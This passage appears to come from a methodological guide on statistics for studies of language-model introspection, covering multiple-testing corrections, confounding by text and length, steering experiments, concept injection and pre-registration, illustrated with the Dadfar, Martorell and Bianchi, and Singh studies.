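The p-values for the first r column are 0.002 for "loop" and "surge", 0.005 for "shimmer", and below 0.0001 for the Qwen pairs. The change in "shimmer" words between paired runs also had a correlation of 0.36 with the change in fluctuation. Dadfar concludes that the model's words track its activations during self-examination and that, except for "surge", they do so only then.

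### Nine tests, or thirty

Dadfar counts nine tests. Six are in the table, and the other three are "surge" in steered runs and the changes in "surge" and "shimmer" between paired runs. He calls all nine pre-specified because he identified the word families in an earlier study of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, before he had any activation data, and because he matched words with metrics by meaning. He says he didn't pre-register the tests.

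The first of these is a real safeguard, because if he fixed a word family on other models, he can't have chosen it for its fit to Llama's activations. His list of words common to the earlier three models includes "loop", "shimmer" and "resonance" but not "surge", "mirror" or "expand", though it gives only examples. He also describes the families as clusters of terms that emerged in runs of the open models, so it is unclear how much he settled beforehand. The boundaries of a family matter too, since leaving "iteration" out of the loop family, for example, could change every count.

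The choice of metrics is less well protected against selection after the fact. He doesn't say when he matched the words with metrics, and a word's meaning can fit more than one metric. "Surge" could go with the largest norm or with the fluctuation of the norm. He matched "resonance" with two metrics, the largest norm and medium-speed swings, and dropped the second after its correlation fell from 0.45 to −0.04 when he corrected for length. He also mentions results for "pulse" and "void" that aren't among the nine. He therefore examined at least twelve relationships, and the total number of tests is unknown.

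One can at least calculate how many were available. Five Llama families and six metrics make 30 pairs. If no pair were truly correlated and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79$$

The average number of false positives would be 1.5. He may not have tested all 30 pairs. But if the data could have led him to test any of them, the problem of forking paths makes all 30 relevant, even if he tested only a few.

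### Bonferroni and Benjamini-Hochberg

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 30 tests, a p-value must be below 0.05/30 ≈ 0.0017 to count as significant. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of any false positive is at most 30 × 0.05/30, or 5%. This holds even if the tests are related, though the correction is then stricter than necessary.

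Dadfar's reported p of 0.002 for "loop" would narrowly fail. Recalculating from r = 0.44 and 50 runs gives about 0.0014, which would narrowly pass. The difference is probably due to rounding. Spearman's rho for the same pair has p = 0.009 and would clearly fail.

The *Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, which he used, allows more results through. It limits the average share of false positives among the results called significant, known as the *false discovery rate*, instead of the chance of having any false positives at all. For a limit of 5%, the steps are:

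1. Sort the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05 × 1/m, the second smallest with 0.05 × 2/m, and so on.
3. Find the last p-value in the list that is no higher than its limit.
4. Call that result and all those before it significant.

Suppose Dadfar had tested all 30 Llama pairs and got p-values of 0.002 for both "loop" and "surge", 0.038 for "pulse" and higher values for the rest. The first three limits are 0.0017, 0.0033 and 0.005. The second 0.002 is below the second limit, so both results count as significant, even though the first is above its limit. "Loop" is significant here only because "surge" has an equally low p-value, yet he doesn't regard "surge" as evidence about self-examination. The guarantee also requires that the tests be independent or positively related in a certain way.

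His nine tests all pass easily. They would still pass if he had run up to 81 more tests with higher p-values, because with 81 more the ninth limit would be 0.05 × 9/90 = 0.005, which equals the p-value for "shimmer". So the number of word families and metrics alone is little reason to dismiss the whole set as chance.

Neither method can correct for tests that are left out of the count. If a researcher tries 30 pairs at each of 80 layers and enters only the best nine results, the software will correct for nine tests instead of 2,400. Dadfar chose Llama's layer 5 because steering there increased self-examination vocabulary most, which is better than choosing it for its correlations. He says he chose layer 8 in Qwen through the same kind of sweep, but he also says he never extracted a direction for Qwen or steered it, so it's unclear how he chose that layer.

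A correction for multiple tests also addresses only correlations that arise by chance. Dadfar tested ten control words, such as "the", "system" and "question", against five metrics. Sixteen of the 50 correlations were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about 2.5. Most of the 16 probably reflect a real relationship, but one that has little to do with introspection.

### Testing whether two correlations differ

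Dadfar's main claim is that the association is specific to self-examination. He cites as evidence the joint pattern of a significant correlation during self-examination and a non-significant one elsewhere. But as Gelman and Stern pointed out in 2006, the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. If the true correlation were 0.4 in both settings, a study with 50 self-examination runs and 25 other texts would still find this pattern about 40% of the time.

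Testing the claim requires the direct comparison made earlier for "loop", which divides the difference in Fisher's z by its standard error:

$$\frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1 - 3} + \frac{1}{n_2 - 3}}}$$

For "mirror", the z values are 0.725 and −0.090. The standard error is 0.258, as it was for "loop", so the difference of 0.815 is 3.16 standard errors. The table gives two-tailed p-values for all five pairs, calculated from the published coefficients. The last column uses the self-examination coefficients without outliers, on the assumption that few runs were removed. It is only a rough check, because the coefficients for outside subjects still include any outliers.

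| Words | r in self-examination | r on outside subjects | p for the difference | p without outliers in self-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Surge | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Mirror | 0.62 | −0.09 | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Expand | 0.58 | −0.14 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Resonance | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.57 |

The data support specificity for "mirror" and, less firmly, for "expand". They do not settle the question for "resonance" or for "loop", the example Dadfar features most.

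Even these p-values may be too low, because the 25 texts for each family cover only a few subjects. The loop texts, for example, cover five subjects, namely roller coasters, knitting, music production, feedback systems and highway interchanges. Texts on the same subject probably have similar vocabulary and activations. If the intraclass correlation were 0.7 for both, 25 texts on five subjects would carry as much information as about eight independent texts, and the p-values for "mirror" and "expand" would rise to about 0.07 and 0.08. Differences between subjects could also have produced some of the 0.60 correlation for "surge", since Dadfar reports a higher average peak norm for texts about electrical surges (3.04) than for texts about crowds (2.59).

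Selection can also create an apparent difference. Vul and colleagues describe a study in which activity in one brain region correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women. The researchers had picked that region because the correlation was high in men, so chance had probably raised the men's coefficient but not the women's. Random data could have produced the same contrast.

If Dadfar picked his pairs partly for their correlations during self-examination, that selection alone would tend to produce correlations that disappear in other texts. The best of 30 unrelated pairs would typically have a coefficient of about 0.32 in 50 runs, and the same pair would average zero in other texts. The outside texts are a useful check on whether a word goes with a metric everywhere, and the "surge" pair failed that check. But testing them does not replicate the original correlation, because only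 new self-examination runs could show whether it would appear again.

### Length as a cause or a consequence

Longer runs contain more words of every kind. If length also changes an activation metric, any common word will correlate with it. This happened with the slow swings, whose total strength grows with the number of tokens and correlated at 0.65 with the word "the". Dadfar then divided the strength by the number of tokens. All correlations with control words in Qwen fell below 0.13, while "mirror" stayed at 0.60 and "expand" at 0.59. This is good evidence that a general effect of length didn't produce those two results.

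He made no such correction for "loop" and autocorrelation. The closest control word was "pull", at 0.40, and all the others were below 0.32. With 50 runs, the difference between 0.44 and 0.40 could easily be due to chance. Even if the counts of the two words correlated at 0.9, which would make the comparison quite precise, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.5. The prompt calls the numbered observations "pulls", so the count of this word may largely reflect how many observations the model wrote.

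A *partial correlation* estimates how closely two quantities would be related if a third stayed constant. With x for the count of loop words, y for autocorrelation and c for the count of "pull", it is

$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\, r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xc}^2)(1 - r_{yc}^2)}}$$

Dadfar doesn't report the correlation between "loop" and "pull" counts. If it were 0.6, the partial correlation would be (0.44 − 0.24)/0.73 ≈ 0.27, with p ≈ 0.06. If it were 0.3, the partial correlation would be about 0.37 and still significant. Whether the "loop" result remains significant after the adjustment therefore depends on this correlation, which he could easily calculate.

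He chooses not to adjust the counts of introspective words for length because he thinks a model that examines itself more deeply writes more text and uses more of these words. If that is right, adjusting for length would remove part of the effect he wants to measure. But a run can also be long because the model gets stuck repeating itself, which could raise both the count of loop words and the autocorrelation without any self-examination.

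Dadfar also replies that the outside texts were longer and contained about nine times as many loop words, yet showed almost no correlation. This is a reasonable point, but a correlation depends on how much the texts vary in length, not on their average length, and 25 texts of similar length would show little effect of length. Calculating every count and metric on, for example, the first 2,000 tokens of each run would hold length constant without any statistical adjustment.

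*Replication Data* (2026), published in March, contains data and code from an attempt to repeat the study. According to its description, the association doesn't hold across models or after correction for length, and the repetitive activations and narrowing vocabulary are due to long generation in general rather than self-examination. The description gives no coefficients or sample sizes, so it's hard to judge how strongly the new data contradict the original. The result still makes length a more serious concern for the "loop" finding.

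### Different pairs in a second model

Dadfar presents the Qwen results as a replication in another architecture. In Llama, "loop" words correlated with autocorrelation. In Qwen, "mirror" and "expand" correlated with slow swings, and "resonance" correlated with the largest norm. He argues that the two models follow the same principle with different vocabulary.

A strict replication would use the same words and the same metric. This was possible because, by his account, Qwen also produced "loop" and "surge" words. He says the significant pairs differ between the models but doesn't give Qwen's coefficients for the Llama pairs. A weak correlation between "loop" and autocorrelation in Qwen would be evidence against the hypothesis that this pair reflects something general about self-examination.

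The broader hypothesis, that in each model some introspective words correlate with some activation metric, is much easier to confirm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 60% with three families and six metrics (18 pairs), and 91% with all eight families from both models (48 pairs). Even if the broader hypothesis is true, a user couldn't infer from it which word to trust in a third model, or what that word indicates.

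Chance is still an unlikely explanation for the Qwen correlations. A Bonferroni correction for 48 tests would require p below about 0.001, and all three p-values are below 0.0001. The correlation for "mirror" also remains when outliers are removed and when ranks are used. It is the best evidence in the study that a model's vocabulary during self-examination is related to its activations, and it is worth testing separately on new runs.

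Dadfar reports several results unfavorable to his claims, including the "pulse" pair and the "resonance" pair that vanished after he corrected for length. He also classified "surge" as non-specific when the control failed, and published his data and scripts, so others can calculate the pairs he left out. He considers a third model family the most valuable next experiment. A third set of pairs would add little if he again looked for whichever words and metrics correlate best. Retesting the correlation between "mirror" and slow swings in Qwen, with new prompts and runs of fixed length, would take fewer resources and could show that the finding was wrong.

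## What a significant correlation shows about self-knowledge

Suppose the correlation between "mirror" words and slow swings in Qwen's activations appeared again in several hundred new runs. Chance would then be a very unlikely explanation, but we still wouldn't know whether the words describe anything inside the model. To get from "the report and the measurement are correlated" to "the model reports its state", a researcher has to defend four further claims:

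1. The internal measurement captures the state that the report is about.
2. Nothing else, such as the topic of the conversation, produces the correlation by influencing both.
3. The report depends on the state.
4. The report depends on that state in particular, and not just as much on others.

A larger sample doesn't establish any of these. They need different experiments, and the eight-model study by Martorell and Bianchi is relevant to all four.

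### A probe read before and after the question

Each of the eight open models (1 to 27 billion parameters) held 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. Martorell and Bianchi built probes for wellbeing (sad to happy), interest (bored to interested), focus (distracted to focused) and impulsivity (planning to impulsive). After every reply, they asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, computed the expected-value rating, and removed the question before the conversation continued, so that no rating could influence a later turn.

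Each rating was compared with probe scores from several places. The score *before the question* is the average over the model's preceding reply. The score *after the question* comes from the token that opens the answer, where the model also computes the probabilities of the digits. The control score comes from the token that opens the model's next reply in the original conversation, which continued without the question.

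| Concept | Change in rating, turns 1 to 10 (points) | Change in probe score, turns 1 to 10 (SD) | Association before the question | Association after the question | Association at the next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | +0.70 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Interest | +0.86 | −0.51 | 0.02 | 0.27 | −0.02 |
| Focus | +0.46 | −0.33 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Impulsivity | +0.30 | +0.64 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

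All figures are averages over the eight models. An association of 0.33 means that when the probe score is one standard deviation (SD) higher, the rating is a third of an SD higher, after adjusting for drift over the turns.

Ratings rise for all four concepts, while three of the four probe scores fall. If the probes are right, someone using the ratings to tell whether a model was becoming less happy or less interested would, on average, get the direction wrong. The ratings look even worse without the adjustment for drift, with 11 of the 32 combinations of model and concept showing a significant negative association and only 7 a significant positive one.

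With the adjustment, ratings are only weakly associated with the score before the question, and for interest and impulsivity the average association isn't distinguishable from zero. The association with the score after the question is several times stronger, reaching 0.88 for interest in LLaMA 8B. Across all 32 combinations, the score before the question explains 1.0% of the variance of ratings within conversations, and the score after it explains 8.4%. The next-reply score explains only 0.5%, so the difference isn't due to reading a single token instead of a whole reply.

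### Whether the measurement captures the state

Inaccurate probes could explain the weak association before the question. Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes without using ratings. In one test, described earlier, a judge model recognised the effect of steering along each probe. In another, they told the models to respond in the happiest or saddest way possible, then deleted the instruction and measured the probe score on the new reply. The score was higher for the happy reply. Across all the concepts, the difference was in the expected direction in all 32 combinations and significant in 31.

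Both tests concern happy-sounding text. Martorell and Bianchi accept that their probes may measure expressed emotion rather than a state that exists outside the conversation. They reply that a self-report that doesn't even follow the emotion in the model's last reply is a poor measure of it. This is fair criticism of ratings as a measure of expressed emotion. But if a model had a mood that didn't show in its wording, these probes could miss it while the ratings followed it.

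Noisy probes would also weaken the association. One measure of a probe's quality is how far apart it scores texts written to express opposite ends of a concept, in standard deviations of the scores. This separation is 3.1 to 6.3 for wellbeing, 2.9 to 4.8 for impulsivity, and 1.5 to 2.6 for interest and focus. The impulsivity probes are nearly as good as the wellbeing probes by this measure, yet the association before the question is only 0.03 for impulsivity, so noise in the probes is probably not the whole explanation.

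A probe can seem to work even in a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found voxels that predicted the emotional content, because the researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests.

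The equivalent control for language models is a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a test that trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. The researchers then fitted the same probes to 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and the trained model's results were not statistically distinguishable from the copies' at any layer. This is probably because a random network still turns "wonderful" and "dreadful" into different activations, so a probe can learn which is which.

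If *k* of *B* random networks do at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Twenty random networks can therefore give a p-value just below 0.05. In a self-report study, one could fit a happiness probe to a randomised copy of the model, run the same transcripts through that copy, and correlate the probe's scores with the trained model's ratings. If this correlation were as strong as the one with the real probe, the words in the transcripts would be enough to explain the original result. But a correlation with random activations can't explain the judge's results, since those came from changing what the trained model wrote.

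When models report on their own sentience, internal measurements are less direct evidence of the state being reported. According to Martorell and Bianchi, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) found that models deny being sentient, and that classifiers trained on the models' activations give no clear evidence that the denials are untruthful. This counts against the idea that the models secretly believe they are sentient. It can't show that they aren't sentient, because a model could treat the denial as true, whether or not it is, if it had learned from its training data that language models have no feelings.

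### Shared causes in the text

A model's rating and its probe score both depend on the input text, so they always have a common cause. Suppose a transcript's cheerfulness correlates at 0.63 with both the rating and the probe score, and that the rating and score have no other connection. Without any self-knowledge, they would then correlate with each other at 0.63 × 0.63 ≈ 0.40, which equals the coefficient for "refreshed" in the Mythos 5 interviews.

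Researchers can adjust for cheerfulness by having a judge model rate each transcript and calculating the partial correlation, but this removes only part of the effect of cheerfulness if the ratings are imperfect. If the judge measured cheerfulness perfectly, the partial correlation would be zero. If its ratings had a reliability of 0.7, the partial correlation would be about 0.17, which would be significant with 400 independent transcripts (p < 0.001).

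A more direct test is to measure how well a predictor without access to the model's internals predicts the same quantities. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, applied this test to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. In the original experiment, a model is given a series of labeled sentences and has to predict the label of a new one. The labels come from the model's own activations, but a model could predict some of them without access to those activations. These labels came from a probe that separates sentences about ethical violations from harmless ones, so a model could get them right by judging the ethics of each sentence.

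Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before fitting the probe. This made the probe direction arbitrary but still well defined, so a model that could inspect its activations could in principle predict the labels. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

Other labels in the experiment came from a principal component of the activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these labels from the sentences' *embeddings*, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the first layer processes it. The classifiers did at least as well as the model.

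They found the same in an experiment by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues. The labels in that experiment describe how strongly a model favours a fact it learned in training, such as Paris being the capital of France, over a false claim in the prompt, such as the capital being Rome. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two of the names in the prompt was right 48% to 57% of the time. The models, choosing among the same three labels, were right 42% to 54% of the time. The classifiers probably had an advantage, because they could learn from up to 450 examples and the models saw only 30. Even so, the result shows that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' accuracy.

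The shuffled labels don't settle whether a model can report its internal states, because it might be able to report states that matter for its work but not an arbitrary direction that plays no role in that work. Singh and colleagues conclude only that the earlier successes don't demonstrate access to internal states, which leaves this possibility open.

Another model can serve as the outside observer. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. The internal measurement was the difference between the log probabilities a model assigned to the two sentences. The self-report was the model's preference when asked which sentence was better English. If a model consults its own probabilities, its answers should correlate more closely with them than with another model's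 probabilities.

A model's answers might correlate better with its own probabilities than with another model's, but this wouldn't prove that it has access to them, because a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. Song and colleagues therefore included models that differed only in the random seed used to initialise them, and measured how similar each pair of models was. The more similar two models were, the better the answers of one predicted the probabilities of the other. Being the same model gave no detectable advantage beyond that similarity. A non-significant result can't exclude a small advantage, but there was no sign of the large one that access to the probabilities might give.

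The same comparison would be easy for happiness ratings. A researcher could run one model's transcripts through a second model and correlate the first model's ratings with the second model's probe scores. If that correlation were as strong as the one with the first model's own probe scores, the ratings would not show that the first model has special access to its own state.

### What the question does to the measurement

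Martorell and Bianchi found that the rating question shifts the probe score by a median of 3.1 SD from its value at the start of the next reply in the same conversation without the question. On average, the models' scores fell for happiness (by 2.8 SD), interest (5.3 SD) and focus (1.1 SD), and rose for impulsivity (3.0 SD).

Asking how long the previous reply was also shifted the scores by a median of 3.1 SD, on average in the same direction as asking about feelings. Martorell and Bianchi conclude that asking for a rating disturbs the state.

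Part of the shift may reflect a change in the model's response style rather than its state. Every question required a bare number, and the probe was read just before the model produced it. The prompt that defined the bored end of the interest probe included an instruction to keep responses minimal, so the probe may partly detect that a very short answer is coming. Interest also had the largest shift. Asking for a bare number that isn't a rating, or letting the model rate itself in a full sentence, would help separate the two explanations.

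The question removes most of the differences between conversations. The score at the start of the next reply has a median correlation of 0.50 with the score at the start of the current reply, but only 0.12 with the score after the question. Some of the conversation's effect remains, since the correlation between ratings and after-question scores rises from 0.14 at turn 1 to 0.30 in turns 7 to 10.

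Asking the models to rate how they had felt while writing their last response only slightly strengthened the association between their ratings and the score before the question. It rose from 0.03 to 0.07 or 0.08 for interest, focus and impulsivity, and hardly changed for wellbeing.

The stronger association after the question is also hard to interpret. At that token the network is about to output a digit, and a direction that separates happy from sad text may partly separate high digits from low ones. Martorell and Bianchi list this among their limitations. They found that the happiness rating is only weakly associated with the happiness score read after the question about length, and they take this as a sign that the rating follows the state produced by its own question. But a probe that detected the coming digit would give the same result, because after the length question the coming digit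 is the length rating. A better check would be to correlate the happiness score after the length question with the length rating.

Anthropic's coefficient of 0.40 for Mythos 5 also uses probe scores taken after the question. That timing may be sensible for those interviews, because a question about being replaced by a newer model, for example, could produce a reaction that didn't exist before. But someone who uses ratings for monitoring usually wants to know what state the model was in before the question, and a correlation with later scores provides little evidence about that.

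### What steering adds

Because steering leaves the text alone, a shared cause in the text can't explain a change in the rating that follows it.

When Martorell and Bianchi steered along the probe for the concept in question, the rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of the 32 combinations and in the opposite direction in 2. Between the strongest downward and strongest upward steering they used for ratings, wellbeing ratings rose by 2.1 points on average and the others by about 0.9 to 1.0. If steering only disturbed the models, a significant effect would be equally likely to go in either direction. The chance that at least 25 of the 27 significant effects would go in the expected direction would then be about three in a million, assuming the effects are independent. They probably aren't entirely independent, but the pattern is still hard to attribute to chance.

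The size of the individual effects is less convincing. Steering in any direction might change a rating, so Martorell and Bianchi also steered LLaMA 1B and 3B along 20 random directions of the same length. The probe direction changed the rating more than any of the 20 in only four of eight cases. In LLaMA 1B, steering along the interest probe changed the interest rating by 0.70 points, while one of the random directions changed it by 3.83. In LLaMA 3B, steering along the focus probe changed the focus rating by 2.77 points, and no random direction changed it by more than 0.70.

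For LLaMA 3B, they also varied the place where they steered:

| Concept | Whole transcript | Everything before the question | Only the last reply | From the question on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.46 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.47 |
| Interest | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Focus | 2.75 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 1.86 |
| Impulsivity | 1.54 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 1.36 |

Each figure is the rating with upward steering minus the rating with downward steering, in points. Steering only the last reply shifted its probe score by 9 to 16 times the score's normal SD but barely changed the rating. The rating therefore depends mainly on the activations during the question and answer, at least in this model. Focus is a partial exception, since steering the earlier conversation had some effect.

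Stated confidence seems to work differently. Kumaran and colleagues (2026) found that a model computes its stated confidence from a representation that it forms while generating the answer and keeps until someone asks how confident it is. Language models can therefore report on an earlier state, even though these mood ratings show almost no sign of it.

Steering also doesn't show how the state affects the answer. Steering towards happiness might make high digits more likely just as it makes cheerful words more likely, without any introspection by the model. The impulsivity results don't fit a simple link between good moods and high numbers. The impulsivity direction points partly away from interest and focus, yet steering along it raised the impulsivity rating in seven of the eight models. A direct test for a general effect on numbers would be to steer towards happiness while asking the model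 to rate the length of the last reply. If that rating also rose, the steering would be affecting numbers in general.

### Whether the report depends on that state in particular

A good happiness rating should follow happiness more closely than it follows interest. Martorell and Bianchi compared every rating with all four probes, read after the question. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of the 32 combinations, while picking one of the four probes at random would give 8 on average. In LLaMA 8B, the wellbeing rating had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and 0.10 with the wellbeing probe.

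A finer comparison finds a little specificity. On average, a rating's association with its own probe was 0.08 below its association with the strongest of the other three. Shuffling the probes among the concepts widened this gap to 0.15 (p = 0.013). The wellbeing rating was the most specific, and its own probe had the strongest association with it in five of eight models. If the models are independent, the probability of five or more by chance is about 0.027, but because wellbeing is the best of four concepts, a Bonferroni correction is needed, which raises the p-value to about 0.11.

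The data don't suggest that the probes all measure much the same thing, which would make this test unfair. The similarity between two probe directions explained only about 3% of the variation in how strongly a rating was associated with another concept's probe, and the correlation between the two probes' scores explained about 11%. Ratings of different concepts correlate at 0.23 on average, compared with −0.10 for the probe scores before the question and 0.02 after it. A general tendency to give higher ratings in some conversations than in others would produce this pattern.

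The self-ratings are also not very specific to the model. Martorell and Bianchi asked the model to rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive the user seemed, and to rate the assistant in the third person on the same concepts. Depending on the concept, the self-rating's association was between 0.31 and 0.44 with the rating of the assistant, and between 0.27 and 0.38 with the rating of the user. For focus, the association with the rating of the user was stronger. One would expect these results if the model based all three ratings largely on the tone of the transcript.

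Larger models improved in some respects. Their self-ratings differed more from their ratings of the user, and their ratings of different concepts overlapped less. But the association between self-ratings and the score before the question didn't change detectably with size in either the LLaMA or the Gemma family, and the ratings didn't become more specific to their own probes. These size trends come from three LLaMA and four Gemma models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so they are a weak basis for predictions about frontier systems.

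### Detecting an injected concept

The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from Lindsey's concept injection experiments. The researcher chooses a concept and adds it to the model's activations, so the text the model reads contains no clue to it. Singh and colleagues agree that this design guarantees *privileged access*, meaning that a correct report must depend on something in the model that the input doesn't reveal. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 correctly reported the injected concept in about 20% of trials at best. There were no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%.

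Singh and colleagues question what the models detect. In Lindsey's trials, "someone injected a thought" and "something unusual is going on" are true in the same trials, so correct answers don't show which of the two a model detected. Singh and colleagues added trials with a "gaslight" prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but did not directly alter its activations.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the basic result, with very few false alarms and a fair number of detections. They also labeled many gaslight trials as injections. "Injection" might have been the closest answer available, so Singh and colleagues ran a version in which the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. Llama then performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3 mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also largely reproduced the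 basic result but failed the three-answer version.

This shows that a general sensitivity to odd situations could explain the detections in these open models. It is weaker evidence about Claude, which outsiders can't steer. Introspection also doesn't require a model to know where a thought came from. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a model could register the content of its state and still be wrong about where that state came from.

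Sensitivity to oddness alone can't explain how Claude named the right concept, but steering also makes related words more likely, so the detection and the name could have separate causes. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), whom Singh and colleagues discuss, argue that models notice that something has changed but can't identify it. Correct names would be better evidence if a model gave them more often than steering's effect on word choice alone could explain.

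Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition, *second-order computation*. The model has to represent something about its own representation, for instance that someone has altered it. They compare this with a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activation norm passes a threshold. The program's reports would be accurate, causally dependent on the activations and impossible to predict from the text, but few people would call them self-knowledge.

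Whether the stricter condition matters depends on the use. The threshold program would be enough for monitoring, because a developer only needs a reliable alarm. But no correlation between reports and states can establish that a model is aware of its own states, since both kinds of mechanism could produce identical reports. To support that claim, researchers would have to trace how the network computes its answer. Singh and colleagues cite work by Macar and colleagues (2026) as a first step.

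### Overclaiming about causal direction

*Overclaiming about causal direction* means concluding that a state causes a report when the evidence fits another causal arrangement equally well, or treating evidence of some causal influence as if it explained ordinary reports. Unlike overclaiming about sign, it can happen even when everyone agrees that the correlation is positive.

A correlation between a rating and a probe score can arise because the internal state influences the rating, because the text influences both, or because the report influences the measurement. The last can happen because a language model takes each token it writes as input for the next, so its words change its later activations. Dadfar measured the activation norm over the same text in which he counted the words. A run that keeps repeating "loop" and "recursive" may have similar activations from one token to the next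 simply because of the repetition, in which case the words would produce the autocorrelation they seem to describe.

In the models discussed here, the activations at a token depend only on that token and earlier ones, so a rating can't influence a probe score read before the question. That makes the earlier score a better basis for a causal claim, although it is only weakly associated with the rating. The score read after the question comes from the same computation as the rating, which makes it hard to separate the state from the preparation of the answer.

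Steering shows that the activations influence the rating. Martorell and Bianchi write that their steering results suggest a causal relation between an internal state and the self-report, and that Comsa and Shanahan (2025) define introspection by this criterion. Under that definition, the claim is reasonable for the cases where steering had a larger effect than it did along random directions. But the results don't show that normal changes in the state explain normal changes in the rating, because steering changed the activations many times more than they vary between ordinary replies.

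For LLaMA 3B and focus, the evidence supports a sentence such as this:

> The model's focus rating was 2.75 points higher when we steered it towards focus than when we steered it away from focus, mostly because of the steering during the question and answer.

In ordinary conversations with the same model, the association between the focus rating and the focus score before the question was 0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.04 to 0.06), so it would be an overclaim to say that the rating shows how focused the model was.

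## Pre-registration

A *pre-registration* is a dated, public record of a study's hypotheses and planned analysis that researchers make before collecting or examining the data. For a study of happiness ratings, it would specify when to read the probe, which layer to use, which conversations to exclude and which control to run, so that the results can't influence these choices.

Pre-registration shows readers which tests the researcher planned, which they need to know to interpret a p-value. If the plan names one test at the 5% level and the researcher reports that test, unrelated quantities will produce a false positive in 5% of such studies. Without a plan, readers can't tell from the published p-value whether the researcher ran only that test or picked the best of many. The researcher can still run further analyses but should label them as exploratory.

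Pre-registration comes partly from parapsychology, the field of Daryl Bem's experiment. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) traces the first registries to medical researchers in the 1960s, who originally set them up to help recruit participants for clinical trials. Pre-registration in today's sense started in 1974, when Martin Johnson introduced it at the new *European Journal of Parapsychology* to make the experiments published there more rigorous.

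### Dated plans, registered reports and plans after a pilot

The simplest way to pre-register a study is to upload the plan to a public registry such as OSF or AsPredicted, which records the date. Some studies of language models keep the record themselves. *The Quine Test* (2026) calls its experiments pre-registered because files in its code repository have timestamps from before the first run. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) also stores a hash of each plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. A matching hash shows that the plan hasn't changed since the researcher recorded it, but readers have to take the researcher's word for the date unless an outsider holds a copy of the hash.

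A *registered report* adds peer review before the results exist. Reviewers can then point out a missing control while there is still time to add it, and a null result has the same chance of publication as a positive one. Van Miltenburg and colleagues proposed this system for language research in 2021.

Researchers can also write the plan after a *pilot*, a small first study that tries out the procedure. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of how small language models handle new words, registered four hypotheses based on its pilot. This is legitimate as long as researchers exclude the pilot data from the final test.

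Taking the expected correlation from a pilot is risky, because promising correlations from small studies tend to be exaggerated. Suppose a pilot of 25 conversations gives r = 0.4. A researcher who trusts this figure will plan 47 conversations for 80% power. If the true correlation is 0.2, the study's power will be about 27%.

### A pilot that supports no conclusion

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) alters one part of a model's computation and asks the model whether anything changed. In matching *sham* trials, he asks the same question without altering anything. His pilot used six benchmark questions and produced 24 complete pairs of trials for Qwen2.5-7B and 20 for Mistral-7B. Neither model distinguished the altered trials from the sham ones.

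Ferrara writes that the pilot "supports no claim about any model". With so few pairs and no check on the method's sensitivity, he couldn't tell whether the models were unable to introspect or the test had failed to detect introspection.

There were even fewer than 24 independent observations, because each of the six questions appeared with two random seeds and two timings of the intervention. If a model always reacts to the same question in the same way, there are only six independent observations. A model that noticed the change on one question in five would then have a 26% chance (0.8⁶) of never noticing it.

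Ferrara used the pilot to check the procedure and plan the sample. He found, for instance, that 17% to 33% of Mistral's answers were unreadable, depending on the condition. He also ran simulations to see how precisely he could estimate d′, a measure of how well a model tells two kinds of trial apart, with different sample sizes. A d′ of 0 means guessing, and a d′ of 1 could mean 69% correct detections with 31% false alarms. The expected 95% confidence interval was 2.9 units wide with 8 questions per cell of the design, 1.2 with 32 and 0.5 with 256.

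The main study has 11,216 complete pairs from the same two models. A randomly chosen altered trial gets a higher detection score than a randomly chosen sham trial 50.07% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Ferrara also included the checks that the pilot lacked. A linear probe on the activations identified altered trials with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, so there was a detectable change to report. A version of Qwen that he trained to report such changes answered all 200 test trials correctly, so the procedure could register a correct report. The null result is therefore informative about these models and this kind of change.

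Researchers should also specify in their plan how they will handle unreadable answers. Ferrara gets a d′ of 0.004 when he drops them and −0.122 when he counts them as no evidence of detection. Neither figure suggests that the models detect anything, but in a study with a small positive effect, this choice could determine the result.

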